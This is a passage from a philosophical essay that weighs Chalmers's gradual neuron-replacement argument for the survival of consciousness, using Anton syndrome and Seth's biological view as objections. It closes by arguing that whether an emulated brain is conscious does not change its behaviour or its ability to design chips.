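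If consciousness vanished suddenly, one replacement must have removed it. The surgeons could divide that step into smaller ones until replacing a single tiny part made the difference between a rich mental life and none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If consciousness faded gradually, at some stage the person would, for example, see only in grey while sincerely praising the colours of a sunset. They would reason normally but be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that consciousness would most likely stay.

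One could reply that people can be badly wrong about their experience. In Anton syndrome, damage to the visual cortex leaves patients blind, yet they insist they can see. But these patients bump into furniture and invent descriptions of things in front of them. The patient in Chalmers's argument would describe everything correctly and show no sign of a disorder, so the syndrome weakens that argument only a little.

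A better reply for a supporter of Seth's view is to doubt that the surgery is possible. A neuron affects its neighbours through chemicals as well as spikes, grows new connections and draws on the blood supply. A replacement that matched all of this might have to be a living cell, and then the final brain would not be a computer. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that perfect replacements are possible. In practice, they would need to match only the effects that matter, but we would still need to know which details we could leave out.

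Performing the surgery wouldn't settle the dispute either. Because the new parts guarantee the same behaviour, the patient would claim to be conscious whether consciousness had vanished, faded or stayed. Chalmers expects that most people would nevertheless be convinced that such patients are conscious once they had friends with partly electronic brains. He may be right about what people would believe, but their belief wouldn't show that the patients were conscious.

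For the same reason, the dispute about consciousness does not affect intelligence defined by behaviour. In all three outcomes, an electronic engineer would design the same chips as before. If Seth is right, an emulation might feel nothing and still do everything Good's argument requires of a designer. The dispute would matter only if consciousness helped to produce behaviour in a way no simulation could copy. An emulation would then behave differently from the original, and people could detect the difference by giving it work to do.
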